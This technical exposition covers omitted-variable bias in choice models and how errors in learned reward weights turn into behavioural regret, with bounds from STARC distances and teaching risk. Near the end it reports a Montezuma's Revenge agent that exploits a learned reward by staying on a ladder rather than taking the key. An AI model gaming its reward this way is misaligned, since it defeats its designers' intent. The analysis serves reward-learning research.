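Wooldridge, in *Binary Response Models*, shows that attenuation leaves this quantity unchanged in the probit case. Write $\hat w=w_1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ for the fitted weights. Averaging the true choice probability over risk gives the fitted one, $\mathbb{E}_z[\Phi(w_1\cdot x+w_2z)]=\Phi(\hat w\cdot x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to feature $j$ gives

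$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[w_j\,\varphi(w_1\cdot x+w_2z)\big]=\hat w_j\,\varphi(\hat w\cdot x),$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The left side is the true average effect and the right side is the effect in the fitted model. Wooldridge asks whether attenuation is truly a problem and answers "Not really".

Mood illustrates the point with simulated data on IQ and university entry, in which girls are more likely than boys to enter at every level of IQ. Adding sex to the model greatly increases the coefficient on IQ. But the average of the boys' and girls' curves almost coincides with the single curve from the model without sex, because both models have to match the same share of entrants at each level of IQ.

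Logit has no equally simple formula, so Cramer ran simulations. Each sample had 3,000 choices, which depended on two independent influences and logistic noise, all with the same variance. Both influences had a true weight of one. Cramer fitted a logit model with and without one of the influences, repeated this 100 times, and then varied the distribution of the omitted influence.

| Distribution of the omitted influence | Other weight, full model | Other weight, after omission | Average effect, full model | Average effect, after omission |
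|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.000 | 0.664 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Logistic | 1.001 | 0.680 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| Two values, 50/50 | 1.002 | 0.606 | 0.121 | 0.121 |
| $t$ with 6 degrees of freedom | 1.006 | 0.687 | 0.132 | 0.131 |
| Lognormal | 1.005 | 0.695 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Two values, 20/80 | 0.997 | 0.677 | 0.130 | 0.130 |

The variance formula predicts a weight of 0.71. The fitted weights are somewhat lower, especially in the 50/50 case, because the combined noise is no longer logistic. The average effect barely changes in any row.

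This stability comes partly from the design, because the influence that stayed in the model was always normal. For a normal variable $x$ with variance $\sigma^2$, the average slope of a smooth function $g$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(x,g(x))/\sigma^2$ by Stein's lemma. A logit fit with a constant matches the modelled covariance between $x$ and the choice to the observed one, just as any Boltzmann fit matches features. The two average effects therefore had to agree in large samples, whatever the distribution of the omitted influence. They may agree only approximately if the influence in the model is skewed or takes only two values.

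Another simulation study, *Is neglected heterogeneity really an issue in binary and fractional regression models?*, also finds that the omission doesn't harm logit estimates of effects averaged over the sample. It finds that probit estimates of the same averages can be biased, and Wooldridge's result for probit relies on the omitted factor being normally distributed. The study also finds that the omission harms estimates of population effects much more seriously.

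### Where the averages stop helping

If the true weight on speed is 1 and the spread from risk is $s=\sqrt3$, the fitted weight is 0.5. When the expressway is one unit faster, the fitted model gives it a probability of $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%, which is correct on average over many such days. But the model gives 69% whatever the risk that day, while the courier takes the expressway only 23% of the time when it is one standard deviation more dangerous than usual and 99.7% of the time when it is one standard deviation safer.

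Knowing the day's risk would not help a learner who has only this fit, because the learner cannot identify the effect of speed at any particular level of risk from the log. Wooldridge makes the same point about any fixed value of an omitted factor. Omitting a factor can also make predictions much worse. In one of Cramer's samples, dropping one of two influences lowered the log-likelihood from −1,198.58 to −1,747.86, which is about 0.18 nats more prediction error per choice than the model with both.

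The averages also depend on how much the omitted factor varies. If the city starts gritting its roads and the courier's two roads become equally safe every day, the courier will take the faster expressway 84% of the time, but the old model will still predict 69%. When the two roads are equally fast, making one slightly faster will now change the choice probability by twice as much as the model predicts.

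### Lee's condition for unbiased weights

Lee (1980), in *Specification Error in Multinomial Logit Models*, a working paper published in 1982, found that omitting variables leaves the other logit weights unchanged if the omitted variables are independent of the included ones among occasions with the same outcome. Independence across all occasions is not enough.

Bayes' rule shows why the condition works. With two outcomes, 1 and 0, and variables that are independent given the outcome,

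$$\ln\frac{P(1|x,z)}{P(0|x,z)}=\ln\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}+\ln\frac{p(x|1)}{p(x|0)}+\ln\frac{p(z|1)}{p(z|0)}.$$

Leaving out $z$ deletes the last term. The term in $x$ stays as it was, and so does the weight on $x$.

Lee's condition is difficult to meet. If the courier takes the expressway on a day when it is slow, the expressway is probably safe that day. Among expressway days, low speed therefore tends to go with low risk, even if speed and risk are unrelated over the whole year. Mood calls the condition "upside-down" because the correlation within each outcome arises from both variables affecting the choice. When both variables matter, the condition usually holds only if they are correlated over all occasions by just enough to cancel the attenuation.

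*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), which covers a model of how people form and drop social ties, adds that the special conditions do not apply to standard conditional logit. In conditional logit, each option has its own attributes, as the courier's routes do, and leaving out factors generally shrinks the remaining weights.

### Why shrinkage fades in large option sets

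When the courier chose from a very large set of routes and risk was unrelated to speed, the fitted speed weight was exactly right. With only two roads, the weight shrinks because ice on the faster road can force the courier onto the slower one. Among a thousand routes, some will be both fast and safe.

Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent chooses among $J$ options. Option $j$ has utility $u_j$ from the listed features and $v_j$ from the omitted factor, which varies independently across options and occasions. The agent chooses it with probability

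$$\frac{e^{u_j+v_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k+v_k}}.$$

When $J$ is large, the sum in the denominator includes so many draws of $v$ that it hardly changes between occasions and stays close to $\mathbb{E}[e^v]\sum_k e^{u_k}$. Averaging the numerator over $v_j$ gives $\mathbb{E}[e^v]\,e^{u_j}$. The common factor cancels, which leaves $e^{u_j}/\sum_k e^{u_k}$, the choice rule with the true weights on the listed features.

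For smaller sets, an expansion gives the size of the shrinkage. Let $p_j$ be the choice probability without the omitted factor, and let $s$ now be the standard deviation of $v$ for a single option. To second order in $v$,

$$\ln \bar P_j\approx\ln p_j-s^2p_j+\text{constant}.$$

If preferences are weak, $p_j\approx(1+u_j)/J$, with $u_j$ measured from its average. The listed weights are therefore multiplied by about $1-s^2/J$. For $s=0.5$ the loss is 12.5% with two options, 2.5% with ten and 0.25% with a hundred. If the omitted factor is strong, the set must be much larger to make the loss small. If $v$ is normal and the options are otherwise equal, the relative variance of the denominator is $(e^{s^2}-1)/J$. For $s=\sqrt3$ this is about $19/J$, which is still 0.19 with a hundred options.

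This depends on the behavioural model. If each option instead has its own independent normal noise, the probit argument still applies, and the weights are still too small by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1+s^2}$ for any number of options.

A Boltzmann fit to whole trajectories can largely avoid the shrinkage because the set of possible trajectories is usually very large. But trajectories overlap. If half the routes cross one bridge, ice on the bridge affects all of those routes at once, and its effect does not average out. An agent that learns the day's conditions only on reaching each junction also still chooses from a small set, a few streets at a time.

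### When the omitted factor comes with a listed one

If risk is correlated with speed, the part of risk that speed predicts shifts the weight by the covariance formula, and the rest acts as noise. In the two-road probit model, let the differences in speed and risk be normal with variance one and correlation $r$. With the courier's earlier weights of 0.5 on speed and −1 on risk, the fitted weight is

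$$\hat w_{\text{speed}}=\frac{0.5-r}{\sqrt{1+(1-r^2)}}.$$

This gives 0.35 at $r=0$, zero at $r=0.5$ and −0.37 at $r=0.9$. As the correlation strengthens, the denominator approaches one, so the shrinkage disappears while the bias becomes severe. The average effect is also no longer reliable in the correlated case, which Wooldridge calls "a much different story". It still describes how choices vary with speed in the log, where risk varies too, but it doesn't predict what would happen if new asphalt made one road faster without making it more dangerous.

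Petrin and Train (2009), in *A Control Function Approach to Endogeneity in Consumer Choice Models*, found a large bias of this kind in American television subscriptions. They studied 11,810 households in 172 local markets. Each household chose between an antenna, basic or extended cable, premium cable and satellite. Cable prices and programming quality both differed between markets, but the data did not include programming quality. Good programming attracts customers and can raise the price, so a model that omits it makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

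To make their correction, they first predicted each cable price from the service's recorded attributes and the prices the same company charged in other markets. They then added the unexplained part of the price to the choice model as an extra variable. A price higher than predicted suggests that the service has something attractive that the data do not record, and the extra variable accounts for its effect on choices.

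The correction changed the price weight for the lowest income group from −0.0202 to −0.1003, making it almost five times as strong. Before the correction, the price weights for the three highest income groups, which made up 56% of households, were positive, which would imply that those households preferred to pay more.

| Household income | Price weight before | Price weight after | Approximate elasticity before | Approximate elasticity after |
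|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $25,000 | −0.0202 | −0.1003 | −0.31 | −1.55 |
| $25,000–49,999 | −0.0053 | −0.0849 | −0.08 | −1.31 |
| $50,000–74,999 | 0.0044 | −0.0750 | 0.07 | −1.16 |
| $75,000–99,999 | 0.0067 | −0.0732 | 0.10 | −1.13 |
| $100,000 and above | 0.0106 | −0.0692 | 0.16 | −1.07 |

An elasticity is the percentage change in a product's share when its price rises by 1%. The table's elasticities are for basic and extended cable. They come from the plain logit formula, weight × price × (1 − share), using the average price of $27.96 and the overall share of 44.8% for every group. Weighted by group size, they average about −0.02 before the correction and −1.25 after it. Petrin and Train use a more elaborate model and report elasticities only for the corrected fits: −1.08 for basic and extended cable, −1.83 for premium cable and −3.77 for satellite. They describe uncorrected aggregate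 demand as upward-sloping, whereas the approximation makes it almost unresponsive to price. Either way, a company relying on the uncorrected model would expect to lose few or no customers by raising its price.

Attenuation cannot explain the change, because it would have shrunk all the weights in roughly the same proportion. The weight on education for basic cable barely moved, from −0.0644 to −0.0640. The weight on the number of cable channels changed sign, from −0.0023 to 0.0026, although the corrected figure is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

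The correction's weak point is its assumption that a company's prices in other markets reflect shared costs and not shared influences on demand, such as an unrecorded advertising campaign. When Petrin and Train repeated the estimate without those prices, they found an even stronger response to price, as expected if the assumption were partly wrong. Another method, which matches the model to each product's share in each market, gave a similar price weight of −0.0922 for the lowest income group.

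The corrected weight is also much less certain, with a standard error of 0.0471, up from 0.0047. The correction raised the log-likelihood only from −14,660.84 to −14,645.21, or about 0.0013 nats per household, so comparing how well the two models predicted these households' choices would have shown almost no difference.

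## How an error in the weights turns into an error in behaviour

Petrin and Train's two sets of price weights predicted households' choices almost equally well, but would have led to very different advice for a cable company about raising its prices. The behavioural error that results from a wrong set of weights depends on how wrong the weights are, which options are on offer, and whether the agent always takes the best option or only tends to.

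### A limit for agents that always take the best option

Suppose an assistant plans the courier's routes. The courier's true weights are $w^*$, but the assistant follows the policy that is best under the recovered weights $\hat w$. Let both vectors have length one, since rescaling $\hat w$ would not change the assistant's choice. Write $\mu^*$ for the feature expectations of the best policy under $w^*$, $\hat\mu$ for those of the assistant's policy, and let $d=\mu^*-\hat\mu$. The regret is $w^*\cdot d$. We also have $\hat w\cdot d\le 0$, because the assistant's policy is best under $\hat w$.

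Now split the true weights into a part along $\hat w$ and a part along a unit vector $u$ at right angles to it, so that $w^*=\cos\theta\,\hat w+\sin\theta\,u$, where $\theta$ is the directional error. Then

$$w^*\cdot d=\cos\theta\,(\hat w\cdot d)+\sin\theta\,(u\cdot d)\;\le\;\sin\theta\,\|d\|\;\le\;\sin\theta\cdot\Delta ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the diameter of the set of feature expectations, the largest distance between any two policies. The term with the cosine cannot be positive as long as $\theta$ is at most 90°. Beyond 90° the cosine is negative, so this term can add to the regret, and the only limit left is $\Delta$ itself. For true weights of another length, multiply the limit by that length.

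With only speed recorded in the courier's log, the directional error was 63° when speed and risk were uncorrelated. The sine of 63° is 0.89, so the regret could be as much as 89% of the diameter. When the correlation was 0.9, the error was 117°, and an angle that large puts no limit on the regret.

Regret reaches the limit when two options a full diameter apart tie under the learned weights and the assistant picks the worse one. Omitted factors produce such ties. For example, a learner without accident records rates two equally fast roads the same, no matter how much more dangerous one is.

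Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, prove that no better limit on regret is possible based on the angle $\theta$ alone. Across all decision problems whose options lie at most one unit apart and whose features never stretch those distances, the worst regret is exactly $\sin\theta$ when $\theta$ is below 90° and 1 when it is 90° or more.

Their result also shows how a learner should act when it has seen some optimal decisions without noise and many candidate weight vectors are consistent with them. It should find the narrowest round cone that contains all the candidates and act as if the cone's central axis were the true weight vector. If the angle $\alpha$ between the cone's axis and its edge is less than 90°, regret on any new problem is at most $\sin\alpha$, and for some sets of candidates no policy can guarantee less regret. This guarantee requires the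 true vector to be among the candidates, so it does not cover a learner whose feature list is incomplete.

### Wide errors that cost nothing and narrow ones that change the choice

The sine gives the worst case over all sets of options, and the error for a particular set may be much smaller. Suppose the courier chooses among three routes, scored from 0 to 10 on speed and safety: a back lane at (0, 10), a ring road at (8, 8) and an expressway at (10, 0). The three points form a triangle with a diameter of 14.1. With true weights of 0.28 on speed and 0.96 on safety, the ring road is worth 9.92, the lane 9.60 and the expressway 2.80.

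| Learned weights (speed, safety) | Directional error | Route chosen | Limit from the sine | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.96, 0.28) | 57° | Ring road | 11.9 | 0 |
| (0.20, 0.98) | 5° | Back lane | 1.2 | 0.32 |
| (1, 0) | 74° | Expressway | 13.6 | 7.12 |

The ring road is the best route for every weight vector between 14° and 76° from the speed axis. The true vector is at 74°, so turning it a little over 2° towards safety changes the choice, but turning it almost 60° towards speed does not. The learner in the last row has no safety feature and, as a result, chooses the worst of the three routes.

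In the middle row the assistant switches from a fast road to the slowest one, but the courier loses only 3% of the available utility because the lane and the ring road are nearly tied under the true weights. Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, show that a small distance between the chosen and the best decision implies a small regret. That small distance implies a small error in the parameters only under an extra condition, which ensures that different parameters lead to noticeably different decisions.

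Near-ties can also make it hard to learn from mistakes. Besbes and colleagues construct a set of candidate vectors whose central axis lies on the edge of the set, 45° from its extreme points. The learner chooses between two options that are almost tied under the axis and takes the slightly better one, and an expert then reveals that the other was right. If the true vector is far from the axis, the mistake adds a lot of regret. But the correction rules out only a thin slice of candidates along the edge, so almost the same mistake can happen again, and total regret grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Besbes and colleagues solve this by enclosing the candidates in a slightly larger cone whose axis lies well inside it, so that total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

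### Noisy agents and the curvature of optimal value

As its weights change, an agent that always takes the best option switches abruptly from one route to another, while a noisy agent shifts its probabilities gradually. Li and colleagues prove a version of this for decisions with a smooth penalty of strength $\lambda$ added to the objective. They show that the best decision moves by at most a constant divided by $\lambda$ for each unit of change in the parameters. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, this bound grows without limit and the best decision can again change abruptly.

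Villin and colleagues derive an exact expression for the regret of a Boltzmann-rational agent. The agent maximises utility plus a randomness bonus equal to its policy's entropy divided by the inverse temperature $\beta$. Let $V(w)$ be the highest value of this sum that an agent with weights $w$ can reach. The expression for regret follows from two facts.

- The slope of $V$ at $\hat w$ is $\mu(\hat w)$, the feature expectations of the policy that is best under $\hat w$.
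- The value of any fixed policy changes linearly with the weights. Under the true weights, the policy fitted to $\hat w$ is therefore worth $V(\hat w)+(w^*-\hat w)\cdot\mu(\hat w)$.

Regret is the difference between the best achievable value and this one:

$$V(w^*)-V(\hat w)-(w^*-\hat w)\cdot\nabla V(\hat w).$$

The last two terms give the height at $w^*$ of the tangent drawn at $\hat w$. Since $V$ is convex, it never falls below its tangent, and mathematicians call the gap a Bregman divergence. With $e=w^*-\hat w$ for the error in the weights and $H$ for the second derivative of $V$, the gap equals

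$$\int_0^1(1-t)\;e^\top H(\hat w+te)\,e\;dt\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,e^\top H\,e .$$

If the curvature matrix $H$ hardly changes between $\hat w$ and $w^*$, halving the error in the weights cuts the regret to a quarter.

The same picture applies to the three routes. Without noise, $V$ is the value of the best route under each set of weights. Its surface is made of flat pieces, one for each route, which meet at creases where routes tie. The 57° error kept the weights on the ring road's piece, where the tangent touches the surface and regret is zero, while the 5° error moved them across a crease. Noise rounds the creases, spreading their curvature over nearby weights.

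### Directions that matter and directions that do not

If actions have deterministic outcomes, the curvature in a direction $v$ is $\beta$ times the variance of $v\cdot f_\zeta$ across the trajectories $\zeta$ that the agent takes, where $f_\zeta$ is the vector of feature totals for $\zeta$. If outcomes are partly random, Villin and colleagues show that only the variation caused by the agent's choices counts towards the curvature. Regret is therefore roughly $\beta/2$ times the variance of the error in utility across the trajectories the agent might choose.

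Curvature is high where the agent is undecided. With $\beta=1$ and two roads that differ by one unit of speed, the curvature for the weight on speed is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the courier takes the faster road. This is 0.25 when $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p=0.99$. An error of 0.5 in the weight therefore produces a behavioural error of about 0.03 when $p=0.5$, but only about 0.001 when $p=0.99$, because a courier with such a strong preference would hardly behave differently.

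In the earlier example with a very large set of routes, $\beta=1$ and the curvature matrix is the covariance matrix of speed and risk. The regret from omitting a factor therefore equals the prediction error: 0.5, 0.375 and 0.095 at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. More generally, when outcomes are certain and $\beta=1$, regret is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the fitted policy to the agent's, the reverse of the order used for prediction error. The two orders agree closely for small errors. In this example, the best-fitting weight on speed therefore also gives the lowest regret, even when it has the wrong sign.

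However, the bonus for randomness offsets part of the loss in utility. At a correlation of zero, the fitted policy has the same average speed as the courier but one unit more risk, which lowers the courier's utility by one unit. The formula gives only half this loss because the fitted policy is more random and so gets a larger bonus. The loss in utility alone is 1, 0.75 and 0.19 for the three correlations, twice the formula's figure each time. All these numbers are for an assistant that follows the fitted policy, noise included, rather than always taking the route with the highest learned utility.

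Some directions have no curvature. At a correlation of one, changing the weights on speed and risk by equal and opposite amounts does not change the differences in utility between routes, so a speed weight of −0.5 caused no regret. Villin and colleagues name two causes of this that exist in any sequential task. One is a state the agent cannot reach. If a district is closed to traffic, any weight on its features leads to the same routes.

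The other is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Over a whole trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs, because each state's potential enters once on arrival and leaves again on departure:

$$\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

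The total reward changes by an amount that depends only on the starting state, so the change is the same for every policy. With a discount factor close to one, this is like paying the courier for entering the city centre and charging nearly the same amount for leaving it.

Villin and colleagues prove that the directions without curvature are the same for all weights. A large weight error along one of these directions therefore causes as little behavioural error as a small one, as long as the environment stays the same. If the closed district opened, the same weight error could cause a large behavioural error.

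In other directions, the quadratic approximation holds only for small errors. If a task has $T$ steps and no feature vector is longer than $B$, the curvature changes by at most a factor of $e^{a}$, where $a=\beta\,T(T+1)\,B$ times the length of the weight error. For ten steps, with $\beta$ and $B$ equal to one, an error of 1/110 could change the curvature by a factor of 2.7. This is a worst case, but the error from an omitted factor does not shrink with more data, so it can easily lie outside the range in which the approximation is guaranteed. The integral, which uses the curvature all the way from the fitted weights to the true ones, remains exact for errors of any size.

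### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The Euclidean distance between two rewards is a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. If $R$ has length one, $R$ and $10R$ are 9 apart but give the same ranking, while $0.01R$ and $-0.01R$ are only 0.02 apart but give opposite rankings.

Using the angle between the rewards fixes the problem in both examples, but potential shaping can distort the angle. If we add the same very large shaping term to $R$ and to $-R$, the two sums point in almost the same direction but still rank policies in opposite orders. Shaping doesn't change how a reward ranks policies, so we have to remove it before we measure the angle.

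Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) built a family of distances on this idea in *STARC*, short for "standardised reward comparison". Skalse and Abate use the following version.

1. Collect all rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping or by moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its expected reward. Keep the shortest of these.
2. Divide it by its length, unless it is zero.
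3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

If the standardised rewards $a$ and $b$ have length one and lie at an angle $\vartheta$ to each other, then $\|a-b\|^2=2-2\cos\vartheta=4\sin^2(\vartheta/2)$, and so

$$\tfrac12\|a-b\|=\sin(\vartheta/2).$$

The STARC distance is therefore the sine of half the angle. It is 0 when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 0.71 when they are at a right angle, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

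Skalse and colleagues prove that such distances bound regret from above and below. They consider the true loss from switching from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks at least as high, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst achievable values. This loss is at most a constant times the distance. For any two rewards, some pair of policies also has a loss of at least another constant times the distance. Both constants depend on the environment.

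These guarantees cover all pairs of policies, not just the best ones. For a single choice among three routes, standardising means subtracting the average utility from each route's utility and dividing the resulting vector by its length. With learned weights of (0.96, 0.28), the standardised utilities are 115° from the true ones, a distance of 0.85, although both make the ring road best. The distance is large because the learned weights wrongly rank the expressway far above the lane. If the ring road closed, the assistant would send the courier onto the expressway, a utility loss of 6.8. With weights of (0.20, 0.98), the distance is only 0.04, even though the assistant picks the wrong route.

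Even so, the distance tracked regret well in tests that compared only the best policies for each reward. Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. A STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that removes potential shaping but does not depend on how the environment works.

The distance is harder to measure in large environments. Skalse and colleagues had to estimate it from samples in a simulated robot-arm task. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between two rewards that differed only by potential shaping, where the true distance is 0, and 1.71 between exact opposites, where it is 2. Sampling noise probably inflated the small distances. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

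### A misfit that vanishes at the best option

Large errors in a utility function can be harmless if they fall on bad options. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, turn this into a condition. Let $f_0$ be the true reward of each option, $f^*$ its highest value and $f$ the learner's approximation. The approximation is gap-adjusted if, for some $\rho$ below one,

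$$|f(x)-f_0(x)|\le\rho\,\big(f^*-f_0(x)\big)\qquad\text{for every option }x.$$

The permitted error is proportional to how far an option falls short of the best. At the best option it is zero, so $f$ equals $f^*$ there. At any worse option,

$$f(x)\le f_0(x)+\rho\,\big(f^*-f_0(x)\big)=f^*-(1-\rho)\big(f^*-f_0(x)\big)<f^* .$$

The best option under $f$ is therefore the truly best one, and regret is zero.

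In one of their examples, $\rho$ is 0.7 and the learner fits the line $0.75x+0.5$ to a reward that peaks at $x=2$. The line gives the correct value of 2 at the peak. At $x=1$ it gives 1.25, and the condition allows a true reward between −0.5 and 1.56. At $x=0$ it gives 0.5, and the condition allows a true reward between −3 and 1.12.

Liu and colleagues study bandit problems, in which a learner chooses repeatedly and sees only a noisy reward for the option it took. If the approximation may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ everywhere, including at the best option, total regret over $T$ rounds unavoidably contains a term proportional to $\varepsilon T$. Under the gap-adjusted condition, total regret grows with about $\sqrt T$, so the average loss per round tends to zero. This is because the approximation errors at the options the learner chooses become smaller as it concentrates on better ones.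 The result requires a small $\rho$, and the more tolerant of their two algorithms allows a value proportional to one over the square root of the number of features.

An omitted factor is unlikely to meet this condition unless the best option on the listed features is also the best on the missing one, as in a city where the fastest street is also the safest. If good options differ in the missing factor, the errors fall where the condition forbids them. The choice can still be correct when the condition fails. For example, the weights (0.96, 0.28) undervalue the lane by 6.8, although it is only 0.32 worse than the ring road, and they still select the ring road.

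### A slight error that leads to the worst policy

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs an example with the opposite outcome. The example has three states, and the agent has two actions, "move" and "stay".

- The common state pays 0. "Move" leads on to the instrumental goal with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is.
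- The instrumental goal pays −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal pays a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state.

The best policy always moves. It spends a fraction $\epsilon/(1+2\epsilon)$ of its time at each goal and earns an average of $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$ per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

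Now suppose the learned reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is $M/20$ instead of −1. Under this reward, staying at the instrumental goal earns $M/20$ per step, while always moving earns $1.05\,\epsilon M/(1+2\epsilon)$. Staying earns more when $\epsilon$ is below 1/19, so an agent that maximises the learned reward then follows the worst policy.

With $M=100$ and $\epsilon=1/50$, the true rewards are (0, −1, 100) and the learned rewards are (0, 5, 100), so the angle between the two vectors is only 3.4°. Always moving earns 1.90 per step under the true rewards and 2.02 under the learned ones. But staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step under the learned rewards, so the agent stays there and receives a true reward of −1 per step. The regret is 2.90 per step, which is the full difference between the best and worst policies.

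This is consistent with the sine limit. Multiplying the length of the true reward vector (about 100), the diameter of the set of possible state frequencies ($\sqrt2$) and the sine of 3.4° (0.06) gives a limit of about 8.5, nearly three times the largest regret possible here. Almost all of the reward vector's length comes from a state in which the agent can spend at most 1/52 of its time, so the rewards are much more alike than their optimal policies.

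Standardising the rewards shows the difference. Leaving the common state takes about fifty attempts, and potential shaping can spread the reward of 100 over them, at about 2 per attempt. For a discount factor close to one, the shortest equivalent rewards are as follows, with all other entries close to zero.

| | Trying to leave the common state | Staying in the common state | Staying at the instrumental goal |
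|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.6 | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Learned reward | −0.3 | −2.3 | 2.7 |

These vectors are 116° apart, a STARC distance of 0.85.

The example also clearly fails the gap-adjusted condition. The learned reward overstates the value of the best policy by only 0.12, because that policy rarely visits the instrumental goal. It overstates the value of staying at the instrumental goal by 6, about twice the 2.90 by which staying there falls short of the best policy. A small error in a state's reward becomes a large error in a policy's value if the agent can return to that state at every step.

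Marklund and colleagues expect such errors because people's choices depend on both what they enjoy and what they anticipate. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike the taste but want the health benefits. A learner that doesn't account for this will count the value of what a useful step leads to as reward for the step itself. The learned reward of (0, 5, 100) is, up to scale, a mixture of 94% true reward and 6% long-run value. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of long-run value, however small, leads to the worst policy in this example if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. For a share of 10%, an $M$ above 900 and an $\epsilon$ below 1/30 are enough.

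An incomplete feature list can cause a similar error. When an omitted feature tends to accompany a listed one, the weight on the listed feature also includes the omitted feature's value. This does harm when an optimiser can obtain the listed feature without the omitted one.

Marklund and colleagues cite a case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge. To finish a level, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key, and after that there is nothing more to earn. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. It received reward for being close to the key, and could keep receiving it only by never picking the key up.

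## How much performance an incomplete feature set can cost: the teaching risk bound

A learner that copies the demonstrator's feature totals is less exposed to small errors in the weights than one that optimises for those weights, because it has to reproduce something the demonstrator did. It can still go wrong on anything the feature list leaves out, and Haug and colleagues worked out how much performance it can lose that way. In their setting, a teacher who knows the true utility demonstrates a policy, and a learner with poorer features looks for a policy that matches the teacher's totals on those features. The result holds for any algorithm that achieves the match.

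### The part of the utility that the learner cannot express

The learner receives $A\phi(s)$ instead of the true features $\phi(s)$, so it cannot detect differences between policies along any vector $v$ with $Av=0$. These vectors form the kernel of $A$. If the courier's log records speed but not accident risk, the kernel is the risk axis, and the learner gives two policies that differ only in risk the same score under any weights.

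With the true weights $w^*$ scaled to length one, the teaching risk is the most that a unit step inside the kernel can change the true utility:

$$\rho(A;w^*)=\max_{Av=0,\;\|v\|=1} w^*\cdot v .$$

We can compute the teaching risk by splitting the true weights as $w^*=p+q$, where $p$ is in the kernel and $q$ is perpendicular to it. For any unit vector $v$ in the kernel, $w^*\cdot v=p\cdot v$, which is largest when $v$ points along $p$. The teaching risk is therefore the length of $p$.

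If $A$ drops a single feature $j$, its kernel contains only two unit vectors, which point in opposite directions along that feature's axis. Their inner products with $w^*$ are $w_j$ and $-w_j$, so $\rho=|w_j|$. If $A$ drops several features, $\rho$ is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. Scaled to unit length, the courier's weights of 0.5 on speed and −1 on risk become 0.45 and −0.89. Leaving out risk gives a teaching risk of 0.89, while leaving out speed would give 0.45.

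### The exact loss when the listed totals match

Use the subscript 1 for listed features and 2 for omitted factors, and let $\mu^T$ and $\mu^L$ be the feature expectations of the teacher and the learner. If the learner matches the listed totals exactly, then $\mu_1^T=\mu_1^L$ and

$$w^*\cdot(\mu^T-\mu^L)=w_1\cdot(\mu_1^T-\mu_1^L)+w_2\cdot(\mu_2^T-\mu_2^L)=w_2\cdot(\mu_2^T-\mu_2^L).$$

The loss is the omitted weight times the difference in the omitted totals. The weights on the listed features cancel, so they don't affect the loss.

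The courier with a very large set of routes is an example, because a Boltzmann fit matches the courier's average speed. The weight on risk is −1, so the loss is the gap between the fitted model's average risk and the courier's. This gap explains the earlier losses of 1, 0.75 and 0.19 at correlations of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. The teaching risk is 0.89 in all three cities, because it depends only on the true weights and the feature list, not on the roads.

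Omitting a feature is harmless when the totals of the listed features determine the omitted feature's total. They always do when speed and risk have a correlation of one, because risk is then a linear function of speed on every route. In other cases, they may do so only for certain demonstrations. Of the three routes scored on speed and safety, the back lane is at (0, 10), the ring road at (8, 8) and the expressway at (10, 0), and the true weights are 0.28 and 0.96. A learner that records only speed sees the courier take the ring road, but can match its speed of 8 by using the expressway on 80% of days and the back lane on the rest. Average safety is then 2 instead of 8, and the courier loses $0.96\times6=5.76$ of the ring road's reward of 9.92.

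If the courier had demonstrated the back lane instead, the learner would have had to copy it exactly, because no other mixture of routes has an average speed of 0. The back lane is worth 9.60, slightly less than the ring road, but demonstrating it guarantees that full value, while demonstrating the ring road guarantees only 4.16.

### The bound for approximate matching

For a general matrix $A$, an exact match means that the difference $\mu^T-\mu^L$ lies in the kernel. By the definition of teaching risk, the loss is then at most $\rho\,\|\mu^T-\mu^L\|$. Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues extends this to a learner that matches only approximately. If $\|A(\mu^T-\mu^L)\|<\varepsilon$, then

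$$|w^*\cdot(\mu^T-\mu^L)|<\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)}+\rho(A;w^*)\cdot\operatorname{diam}\mu(\Pi).$$

Here $\operatorname{diam}\mu(\Pi)$ is the same diameter as in the sine limit, and $\sigma(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches a vector at right angles to its kernel. The proof splits $\mu^T-\mu^L$ into two parts:

- The part inside the kernel is no longer than the diameter, so it changes the true utility by at most $\rho$ times the diameter.
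- The part at right angles to the kernel produces the whole mismatch that the learner can see. Its length is therefore less than $\varepsilon/\sigma(A)$, and since $w^*$ has length one, it changes the utility by less than that.

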